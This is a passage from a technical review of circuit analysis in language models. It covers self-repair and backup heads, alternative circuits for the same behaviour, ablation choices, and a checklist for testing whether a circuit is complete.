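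Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two neurons that supported the right verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

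To define a dose, let a be a core neuron's activation on the original statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m, and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. A dose of λ sets the neuron to

m − λΔ/2

A dose of 1 keeps the neuron's original activation, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's. A dose of 0 sets the activation to the midpoint between the two, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is processing.

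Ahmad and colleagues then measured E, the contribution of a later unit to the right verdict. The units were mostly single neurons, along with some directions in the outputs of attention heads. They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1,

E = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution without the core's signal, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. A unit is a "relay", which passes the signal on, if γ is positive, and what Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight if γ is negative.

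For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. In the intact model, the neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by 0.79. It lowers that preference by only 0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and has almost no effect when the signal is reversed. Researchers who ablated the core would measure a gain of 0.40 and might call it repair, even though the neuron still lowers the preference for the right verdict.

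Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of the core. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other units.

The responses were gradual, whereas a component that switches on only when the core fails should stay flat at first and then rise. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted the responses at these doses better, and the response levelled off beyond −1. The evidence therefore supports a smooth response within the normal range of activations more than it supports an exactly linear one.

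The dose may also help explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on one statement and 2 on its partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3, far past the partner's value, so it is not a neutral way to remove the neuron. The same ablation also gives a different dose for every pair of prompts. Even mean ablation, which is neutral on average, pushed Name Mover 9.6 outside the normal range for 40% of sentence pairs in the indirect object task.

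Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on that task too, using Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Their intervention could reach ten of the heads they examined in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and two barely responded. The tenth, Negative Name Mover 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, through which it seems to receive much of the core's signal.

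Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. It is the other Negative Name Mover and is known to suppress the name the model is about to predict, so its response fits the theory well. The five backups that followed the law had much weaker slopes, between −0.13 and −0.02.

However, a negative slope shows only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. This is true of a head that opposes the right answer in the intact model, but also of a backup that takes over gradually. For example, another Mistral neuron has an own value of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues classify it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a dormant backup. Their law rules out backups that switch on suddenly, but not those that take over gradually.

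Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "Mary", and they may do so less once the Name Movers are removed, but this can't fully explain how the model compensates. The logit difference fell by only 5% without the Name Movers, so other components must be raising the logit of "Mary", whether or not they did so before the ablation. Gong and colleagues found that, with the Name Movers removed, freezing the outputs of the heads their method selected at their original values sharply reduced the logit difference. This shows that changes in those heads matter, but not whether the heads raise the logit of "Mary" more or lower it less, since preventing either change would reduce the logit difference.

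Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their main evidence comes from one task, in which they read the answer from a single token, and that the law may not hold for longer generated text. The indirect object test covers only ten heads in one small model. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes in three prominent neurons. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way deleting it does.

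### Do backups belong in the circuit?

If compensation comes from a component that had been counteracting the removed one, that component belongs in a complete circuit because it affects the intact model's output. However, it does not provide another way to produce the behaviour. The behaviour may survive the ablation partly because the two components had been cancelling each other, which is not the kind of redundancy that the argument from ensembles predicts.

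Backups are harder to classify. As Niels and Iván noted, they matter for predicting the effect of an ablation but not for describing the intact model. On one view, a component that acts only after damage is not part of the normal mechanism, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle, so leaving out a dormant backup is not a mistake about normal behaviour. Ablation can also put a model into internal states that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of these states, as the self-repair due to normalisation seems to be.

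Gong and colleagues argue instead that explanations of self-repairing models must include the backups. An explanation without them wrongly predicts that removing the Name Movers will destroy the behaviour. Excluding backups would also make completeness depend on which component acts first. If two heads can do the same job, and the later one is inactive only because the earlier one has already done it, the model's ability to do the job depends on both.

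Another reason to include the backup heads in GPT-2 small's circuit is that they can act even when the model is undamaged. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names in ordinary text. They also start moving names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may detect the same unfinished task, and that the first to complete it signals to the others that it is done. If so, a circuit without the backups could describe the test sentences correctly but fail on other sentences where the backups move the names.

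Self-repair wouldn't make every component replaceable. Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of it for previous-token and induction heads, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. They also describe the S-Inhibition Heads as part of a specialised circuit that other layers could not easily duplicate. Later heads may be able to copy a name when the Name Movers are missing, but they still depend on earlier heads to determine which name to copy.

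## Several different circuits for the same behaviour

The third premise of the argument against complete circuits is that whole routes outside a circuit also support the behaviour. Backup heads in GPT-2 small don't establish this, because they provide an alternative for only one step of the indirect object task. Researchers have found many cases in which different circuits reproduce the same behaviour. These cases are weaker evidence for separate routes than they appear, because two circuits can both pass the usual tests and still depend on the same few connections.

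### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons. On average, 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, giving about 45,500 explanations for one network.

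The 85 circuits represent fewer than 85 separate mechanisms, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another circuit that is counted separately. But many of the explanations contradict each other about which intermediate results the network computes.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it's hard to predict from these results how many alternative explanations they have.

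### Searching for circuits with little overlap

No one can check every circuit in GPT-2 small, so Chen and colleagues searched for alternatives by optimisation. They gave each edge an adjustable score that determines how likely the search is to keep it, and set all the other edges to zero. Training changed these scores but not the model's weights. It minimised

fidelity loss + λ₁ × sparsity loss + λ₂ × completeness loss + λ₃ × overlap loss

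The fidelity loss is high if the circuit performs the task badly, and the sparsity loss is high if it has many edges. The completeness loss is high if the rest of the model can still do the task. The new term, the overlap loss, is the sum of the probabilities of keeping edges that belong to earlier circuits, divided by the total number of edges. It pushes each search away from the circuits already found.

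On the indirect object task, this produced a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. Those 96 edges are 4.1% of all the edges in A or B, compared with 18.5% for two circuits from searches without the overlap loss. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits shared 5–11% of their edges and scored at least 91%.

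A and B overlap more in their nodes than in their edges, so they largely connect the same nodes in different ways. Each uses around 70% of the nodes in the graph, and 64% of the nodes in either circuit are in both.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for the task, averaging 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the circuits used 7,382 edges, or 23% of the model's total, and the twentieth still added 141 new ones. If a complete circuit must include every alternative, as the fourth premise requires, then the one for this single task would need nearly a quarter of the model's edges.

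Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. But if each circuit were an independent random 3% of the edges, almost certainly no edge would appear in all 20. The 11 shared edges are also important, since they score over 90% on their own.

### The three-edge core

Within those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three that form a chain from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain scores 86.7%.

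The 20 circuits depend heavily on this chain. Removing its three edges lowered the circuits' average accuracy from 99.6% to 52.3% (guessing would give 50%). When the researchers excluded the three edges from the start, the search found no circuit that scored above 80%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that no single edge is necessary. In the otherwise intact model, deleting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. If the edges mattered only as a chain, deleting one would do as much damage as deleting all three, so they must have other roles in the full model. It is unclear why deleting two is so much worse than deleting one.

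They also divided the sentences by the order of the names. With the three edges ruled out, the search still found good circuits for sentences in which the right name comes first, and others for sentences in which it comes second. But these circuits may perform an easier task, because a much simpler rule works within each group. If the right name always comes first, for example, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name, without detecting that the other name occurs twice.

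### Why removing one circuit disables the other

The removal test, which ablates a circuit and measures what the rest of the model can still do, gives a puzzling result for A and B:

| Edges kept | Number of edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1,158 | 100% |
| Circuit B | 1,289 | 100% |
| Everything except A | about 31,300 | 46.2% |
| Everything except B | about 31,200 | 45.8% |

When circuit A is removed, the model does no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in circuit B remain and B performs perfectly on its own.

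The most likely explanation is that the missing 96 edges contain something both circuits need. All 20 circuits in the larger collection include the three-edge chain, so removing any of these circuits also removes the chain, and removing the chain alone is enough to push the full model below chance. A and B very probably share the chain too, which would make them like the earlier example, where removing either of the two alternative circuits also removes their shared component S.

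Interference could also contribute. B works when everything else is set to zero, but in the model without A it runs alongside about 30,000 other edges, which may push the output towards the wrong name. Testing the 1,193 remaining edges of B alone would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The removal test is also weaker evidence here than usual because the search optimised for it. The completeness loss rewards any choice of edges whose removal ruins performance, even if those edges matter for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani found that this problem can arise without such optimisation. Ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLPs hurt an unrelated task about as much as the original one, because the two tasks' circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

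Circuits A and B both pass the removal test, so passing it can't show that a circuit is the only one. It also doesn't show that A and B are separate routes, because if B were a separate route, the model should still work without A.

### Did the search find these circuits or create them?

The search can switch about 32,500 edges on or off until the ones left on score well. Setting the edges it switches off to zero also puts the model in a state it never normally enters. The resulting circuit might therefore compute the answer in a way the intact model doesn't.

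The three-edge circuit may be an example. Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, so in the intact model it normally lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer. The circuit keeps an input to the head's values but none to its queries or keys, which forces the head to weight all positions equally. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, a head that lowers the logit of whatever it copies would lower "John" more. The circuit probably gets the right answer from this difference in name counts.

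*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives another example of how zero ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to capital-city questions by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other such questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on rather than information about a particular city.

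Different circuits also appear without zero ablation, but they tend to overlap more. Chen and colleagues repeated the indirect object experiment with two other methods. The first, ACDC, removes edges one at a time, and the researchers varied only the order in which it tested the heads in each layer. The second, Edge Pruning, optimises a mask but replaces missing edges with activations from other inputs rather than zeros.

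| Method | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC, resample ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to choose the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the model's full output | 499 | 226 | 787 |

With resample ablation, about half of an average ACDC circuit appeared in every run, compared with a seventh under zero ablation. Edge Pruning was also much more consistent when a circuit had to match all of the model's output probabilities rather than just choose between two names. Some of the variety therefore comes from setting an easy target. But variety remains under stricter conditions, since even the most consistent method had only 29% of its edges in every run.

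### Why many circuits might exist in theory

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that alternative circuits should be common. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many ways to choose the edges that some very different sets should have nearly the same sum.

To make this precise, suppose that each circuit has s edges and no edge changes any logit by more than B. Divide the range of possible sums into cells of width δ. The number of cells is at most

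K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where D is the number of logits per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K circuits, at least two must fall into the same cell, so their contributions differ by no more than δ. With enough circuits per cell, some pair will also share few edges. If both circuits' logits are close enough to the full model's, they will make the same predictions as the model.

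The proof assumes the last condition. Two circuits can agree closely with each other while both differ from the full model. The assumption that contributions stay fixed is also doubtful for a circuit that omits 97% of the edges, since later layers would receive very different inputs.

The counting step can also fail. The proof treats each head and each MLP as one removable part, so GPT-2 small has 156 parts and 2^156, or about 9 × 10^46, possible circuits. With ten cells per logit and two logits per prompt, 24 prompts are enough to give 10^48 cells. That is more cells than circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees that any two circuits will match. Matches may still be common, because similar prompts tend to produce similar logits, but this would need to be tested by experiment.

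### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz tested alternatives exhaustively on a smaller scale. The experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model presumably has to identify the main character, Simba, before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

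This made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Overall, it changed the preferred answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

A group of 12 neurons has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. Two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer on their own for 3 of the 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

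Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the logits of the right answer and the intermediate one. Pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Simple addition of the neurons' effects could explain this. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, any six neurons are enough to change the answer, so either half of the group can do it alone. If the margin is 3.2, with the same neurons, it takes seven, and any two sets of seven must share at least two neurons. In the real models, adding up the neurons' separate effects, with some rescaling, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets.

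Finding two disjoint subsets therefore doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. The experiment also tested which neurons can change an answer, not whether a few neurons can produce it. It covered only small models and changed activations only at the last token of the prompt.

### Many small contributions

The ensemble view suggests that a prediction may depend on a great many small contributions. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured such contributions directly in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct effect of one unit (an input token, position, learned feature or output logit) on another.

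A virtual weight counted as helpful if removing it made the model's predictions worse on average. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful. Measurement noise alone would make many useless weights look helpful, but after excluding those whose effect might be zero, tens of percent were still helpful. An estimated 90% of the benefit came from 2.4% of all the virtual weights. That is still about 8 million weights, almost three times as many as the original model has parameters. Getting 99% of the benefit would take 13.6% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million.

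These figures describe the model's performance on all its training text, and a single behaviour might need far fewer weights. They also depend on the choice of units, and the researchers suspect a better choice would give a sparser description.

A large number of contributions also doesn't mean that they are redundant. If removing a weight makes predictions worse, the other weights haven't fully replaced it. In one of the researchers' examples, three paths act together like an ensemble to predict the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", though none of them would get it right alone. The path directly from the current token favours " Mrs", the path through attention favours "ely", and the path through the MLP favours "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" wins when the model adds the scores.

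### Different edges, same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model must predict the target. The paper uses ACDC with resample ablation to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with words drawn from four frequency ranges and a mixture of them.

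In Pythia-1.4B, most of the difference between the circuits for common and rare words came from the search used to find them. Two circuits for the same frequency range shared only 38.5% of their combined edges, barely more than the 36.6% shared by circuits for different ranges.

Edges that appeared under only one condition couldn't do the task alone. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy on other frequency ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared under most conditions recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy. Swapping internal states between rare and common words didn't disrupt the copying.

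To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

Here too, removing a circuit drastically reduced accuracy, to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. The search used neither zero ablation nor a completeness loss, so those choices alone don't explain the puzzle about A and B. A common core explains both results, since different searches can add different optional edges to the same essential ones.

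Still, a model may use different mechanisms for different inputs to the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with different syntax. A circuit for one variant often failed on another, and sometimes neither circuit worked on the other's variant. But a mechanism that handles only passive sentences isn't a second route for active ones. A circuit that omits it is incomplete because the test sentences were too narrow, not because the network resembles an ensemble.

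### Looking for a second circuit after removing the first

A more direct test is to delete a circuit and search again in what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for the distinction between people and inanimate causes. A model should complete "The bridge was inspected by the" with a word for a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". The researchers measured how strongly the verb shifted GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters towards nouns for people or nouns for inanimate causes.

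In each model, they found a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of this shift. When they deleted it and searched again, no new circuit reproduced more than 0.05%. When they deleted just the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuits reproduced only 1.6–5.6%. By contrast, deleting any of the other sets of 20 they tried left at least 58% of the behaviour intact.

This is good evidence against a compact, fully separate second circuit for these sentences, but weaker evidence against partly separate ones. The models had already lost at least 94% of the behaviour once the top 20 connections were removed, so a second search had little left to find. One of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP, which many later components probably depend on. If a second circuit also starts with that connection, deleting the first circuit disables it too.

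The two studies may be compatible, because models could have several routes that pass through the same essential connections. Chen and colleagues' search could find such routes because it discouraged shared edges without forbidding them. Punzo and colleagues also note that a backup might become visible only with many more connections or a different search objective.

### What this means for the third premise

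The third premise is that routes outside any small circuit also support the behaviour. This combines two claims. The first is that other connections contribute to the behaviour or could form another working circuit. The evidence for this is strong, although the number of alternative circuits depends on the search method and on how closely a circuit has to match the full model.

In most of these experiments, the rest of the model could not produce the behaviour without the circuit, contrary to the other claim. Removing a circuit reduced performance on the indirect object task to chance, copying to almost zero, and the distinction between people and inanimate causes to a small fraction of its original strength. The backup heads in GPT-2 small replace only one step of its circuit. These results suggest that models have alternatives for some steps but little or no substitute for others, which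 is not what we would expect if they had many nearly independent paths.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control behaviour. Circuits A and B are equally good at predicting which name GPT-2 small will choose. But for someone who wants to disable the behaviour, knowing the few edges the two circuits share is more useful than having either list of more than 1,000 edges.

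## How to measure completeness in practice

No single score can show that a circuit is complete. Faithfulness, removal and subset tests each miss certain omissions, and all of them depend on the ablation, the inputs and the size of the circuit. A defensible claim therefore needs several tests:

1. Fix the behaviour, the inputs and the measure before looking for the circuit.
2. Choose an ablation that suits the question, then repeat the tests with others.
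3. Plot faithfulness and the removal test for circuits of many sizes.
4. Search for the parts of the circuit whose removal affects the circuit and the full model most differently.
5. Compare the circuit with random sets of the same size and the same mix of components.
6. Look for a second circuit.
7. Ablate components outside the circuit to find any that oppose it.
8. Repeat the tests on fresh inputs and on other tasks.

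### Behaviour, inputs and measure

Most discovery methods average each edge's importance over a whole dataset and return one circuit, so what the circuit describes depends largely on the choice of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

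Inputs can also be too narrow. The same paper compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of a task, and each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Researchers should therefore report scores for each kind of input as well as the average.

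The usual faithfulness score has a further problem, which is that it can rise above 1 or fall below 0. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found that this happens often when the circuit is meant to explain a single prompt. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, they measured the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04, or −0.16 on a corrupted version of the question, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives this circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, even though it prefers the right answer and the model doesn't. Wu and Barez propose

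1 − min(|F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(M′)|, 1)

where F(M′) is the model's score on the corrupted prompt. This penalises overshooting as much as falling short, and gives the marketing circuit a score of 0. It doesn't show in which direction the circuit missed, so researchers should report the raw scores too.

An average can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits reproduce both a model's correct answers and its errors. One of its tests replaces each component outside the circuit with a constant chosen to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. Large gaps in agreement remained on the indirect object task even with these constants.

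### The choice of ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or its complement

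The paper compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

These choices partly determine what the circuit has to do. If mean or resample ablation uses activations from sentences with the same template, the circuit doesn't have to handle the template. The direction of the intervention also matters. If an experimenter restores the circuit's normal activations in a corrupted run, the restored signal can also flow through edges outside the circuit, and the experimenter may attribute their effects to the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit in a normal run prevents this.

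A more lenient ablation can also produce worse circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most weights are zero. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations and much less complete.

Comparisons between sets of components can be more stable across ablation methods than absolute scores. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backup heads was similarly stable. Across four replacement values, it ranked a random backup above another random head 94–97% of the time, compared with 60–75% for ablating heads one at a time.

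### Size, worst cases and random controls

Researchers often choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, commonly 80%, which allows a fifth of the behaviour to go unexplained. Plotting Arora and colleagues' two scores, faithfulness and how much of the behaviour remains after the circuit is removed, against circuit size is more informative. If faithfulness rises quickly to 1 and levels off, and the removal score falls to 0 at about the same size, then a small circuit is a fair summary. If faithfulness climbs slowly until the circuit is the full model, the behaviour is spread over many components and any cut-off is arbitrary. If faithfulness rises above 1 and then falls, some of the components added later oppose the behaviour.

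Random sampling isn't enough for the subset test, as work on the indirect object circuit showed. Even with a targeted search, the largest gap found is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a paper should report how many sets it tried. Ablating a known group of heads and then testing the others, as Gong and colleagues did, is a good way to find promising sets.

Random controls test whether a circuit matters more than other sets of the same size, since removing almost any large set of components does some damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. This is a weak test of completeness, because a circuit can do far better than chance and still omit a great deal.

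The controls should also match the circuit's mix of attention heads and MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are only about 4% of these components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set drawn from all components would be mostly heads, and removing it would probably do less damage whatever the task. Li and Subramani therefore gave each control set the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs as the circuit.

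### Second circuits and hidden opposition

A search for a second circuit should combine the two methods from the previous section. Deleting the first circuit and searching again can find only fully separate routes, while penalising overlap with it can also find partly separate ones. Researchers can then remove the shared connections to see whether either route works without them.

Components that oppose the behaviour also need their own test, because removing them along with everything else outside the circuit can inflate the circuit's score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a possible example from experiments on several languages. In Llama-3B, keeping only one comparison set of heads often gave the highest score, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the high scores may reflect redundancy or the absence of interfering heads.

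The remedy is to ablate components outside the circuit, individually and in groups, with the rest of the model intact. Any components whose removal strengthens the behaviour belong in a full account of it.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass the removal test because it contains parts that the model needs for nearly everything. To check for this, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they removed the other tasks' circuits instead. They call the difference the specificity gap. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on it about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

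They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They also measured consistency, the share of a single prompt's selected components that belong to the task's circuit. EAP-IG and RelP are two ways of estimating importance from gradients.

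| Components | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were important for most tasks, since removing them usually did more damage than removing a matched random set. But they were barely specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. Mean ablation gave similar results, with average gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

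Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific, but a task's circuit omitted about 96% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt. A neuron circuit might therefore be nearly complete for one prompt, while the circuit for the whole task is far from complete for any prompt. The neuron circuit for indirect objects was an exception to this specificity, because removing it didn't affect accuracy on that task. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of learned features behaved much like neuron circuits.

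Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### A worked example: learning labels from a prompt

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt lists short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after bad ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A margin of 2 means that the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the other.

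In their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the circuit has four main groups of heads:

- Writers, in the middle layers, record at each label what class of sentence came before it.
- Readers, in later layers, find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them to the last position.
- Copiers turn the copied information into logits.
- Brakes lower the logit of the most recent label, which the readers tend to favour.

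Gao and Gao first added up every head's and MLP's direct contribution to the margin. The total matched the model's margin to within about 0.05 nats on average. They note that this does not test faithfulness, because the final vector is the sum of these contributions by construction. The totals would match just as well in an untrained network, or if Gao and Gao had misunderstood what every head does.

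The sum also credits only the component that writes to the output. Replacing the unlabelled sentence with one of the other class, so that the other label became correct, moved the margin by 1.33 nats, of which the readers' direct contribution accounted for only 0.36. The readers also affect the margin indirectly, because later layers use what they copy. In a separate patching experiment on pairs of prompts that differed in the class of a sentence, about 60% of the difference in margin passed through just 20 readers.

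To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept 79 heads and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt. They replaced outputs only at the last position, so the test covers how the model reads the labels but not how the writers record the classes.

| Heads kept | Margin with symbol labels (foo, bar) | Margin with rare-word labels (quil, zorp) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
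| The 79-head circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| The 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set of 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The 79 heads kept 49% of the margin with symbol labels and 59% with rare words. With mean ablation, they kept 60% and 77%. Gao and Gao summarise these results as about 60%.

Most of the shortfall came from the first 20 layers, whose heads help work out the class of the new sentence. Gao and Gao ablated all 640 heads in these layers one at a time, and 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. But together, the heads in these layers that were outside the circuit contributed 0.16 nats with symbol labels and 0.29 nats with rare words. This is close to the ensemble view's prediction that hundreds of heads each contribute very little. As in the additive toy model, the omission showed up as low faithfulness.

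The 189-head circuit has the opposite problem. Gao and Gao added 110 heads found using meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and the circuit's margin rose to more than twice the intact model's. So the heads still outside the circuit must, on balance, lower the margin in the intact model. Tests on separate groups of layers support this. Removing the remaining heads in layers 20–27 raised the margin by 0.40 nats with symbol labels and 0.99 nats with rare words.

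Gao and Gao call their larger circuit, which has 189 heads, complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough heads to produce the behaviour but leaves out many that restrain it. With symbol labels, the gap between circuit and model grew from 0.28 nats for the 79-head circuit to 0.89 for the larger one. The usual faithfulness score for the larger circuit would be about 2.3. Wu and Barez's formula, applied to the average margins with the no-heads run as the baseline, would give 0.59 for the smaller circuit and 0 for the larger one.

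The choice of replacement values nearly led to wrong conclusions twice. When Gao and Gao used average outputs on ordinary text, the circuit kept none of the margin, but keeping a random set of heads or no heads did equally badly. The replacement had disrupted the model too much for the test to distinguish between them. In another version, the replacement values came from the same prompt with a different pair of labels, so they still carried useful information. The 79-head circuit then scored 0.49 nats above the intact model with symbol labels, rather than 0.28 below.

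Gao and Gao also confirmed their groups of heads on new prompts. Removing 20 reader heads chosen on one set of prompts lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on another set, while removing 20 random heads changed it by 0.02. But the circuit depended on the kind of label. When the labels were meaningful words, the heads found using invented labels kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that depends on the examples. They had expected to find at most ten more heads in the last eight layers, but found 37.

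They ran a removal test on the instruction-tuned version of the model. With symbol labels, removing the 189 heads at the last position lowered the margin by 0.61 nats and removing every head lowered it by 0.60, so the other heads could not do the task alone.

Gao and Gao did not test whether each head matters once others are missing, and they report no search for worst-case subsets or a second circuit. Their results suggest such tests would be worthwhile, because ablating the unnamed heads of layers 22 and 23 together lowered the margin with rare words by 0.36 nats, while their separate effects added up to a loss of only 0.01 nats.

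### What formal guarantees prove
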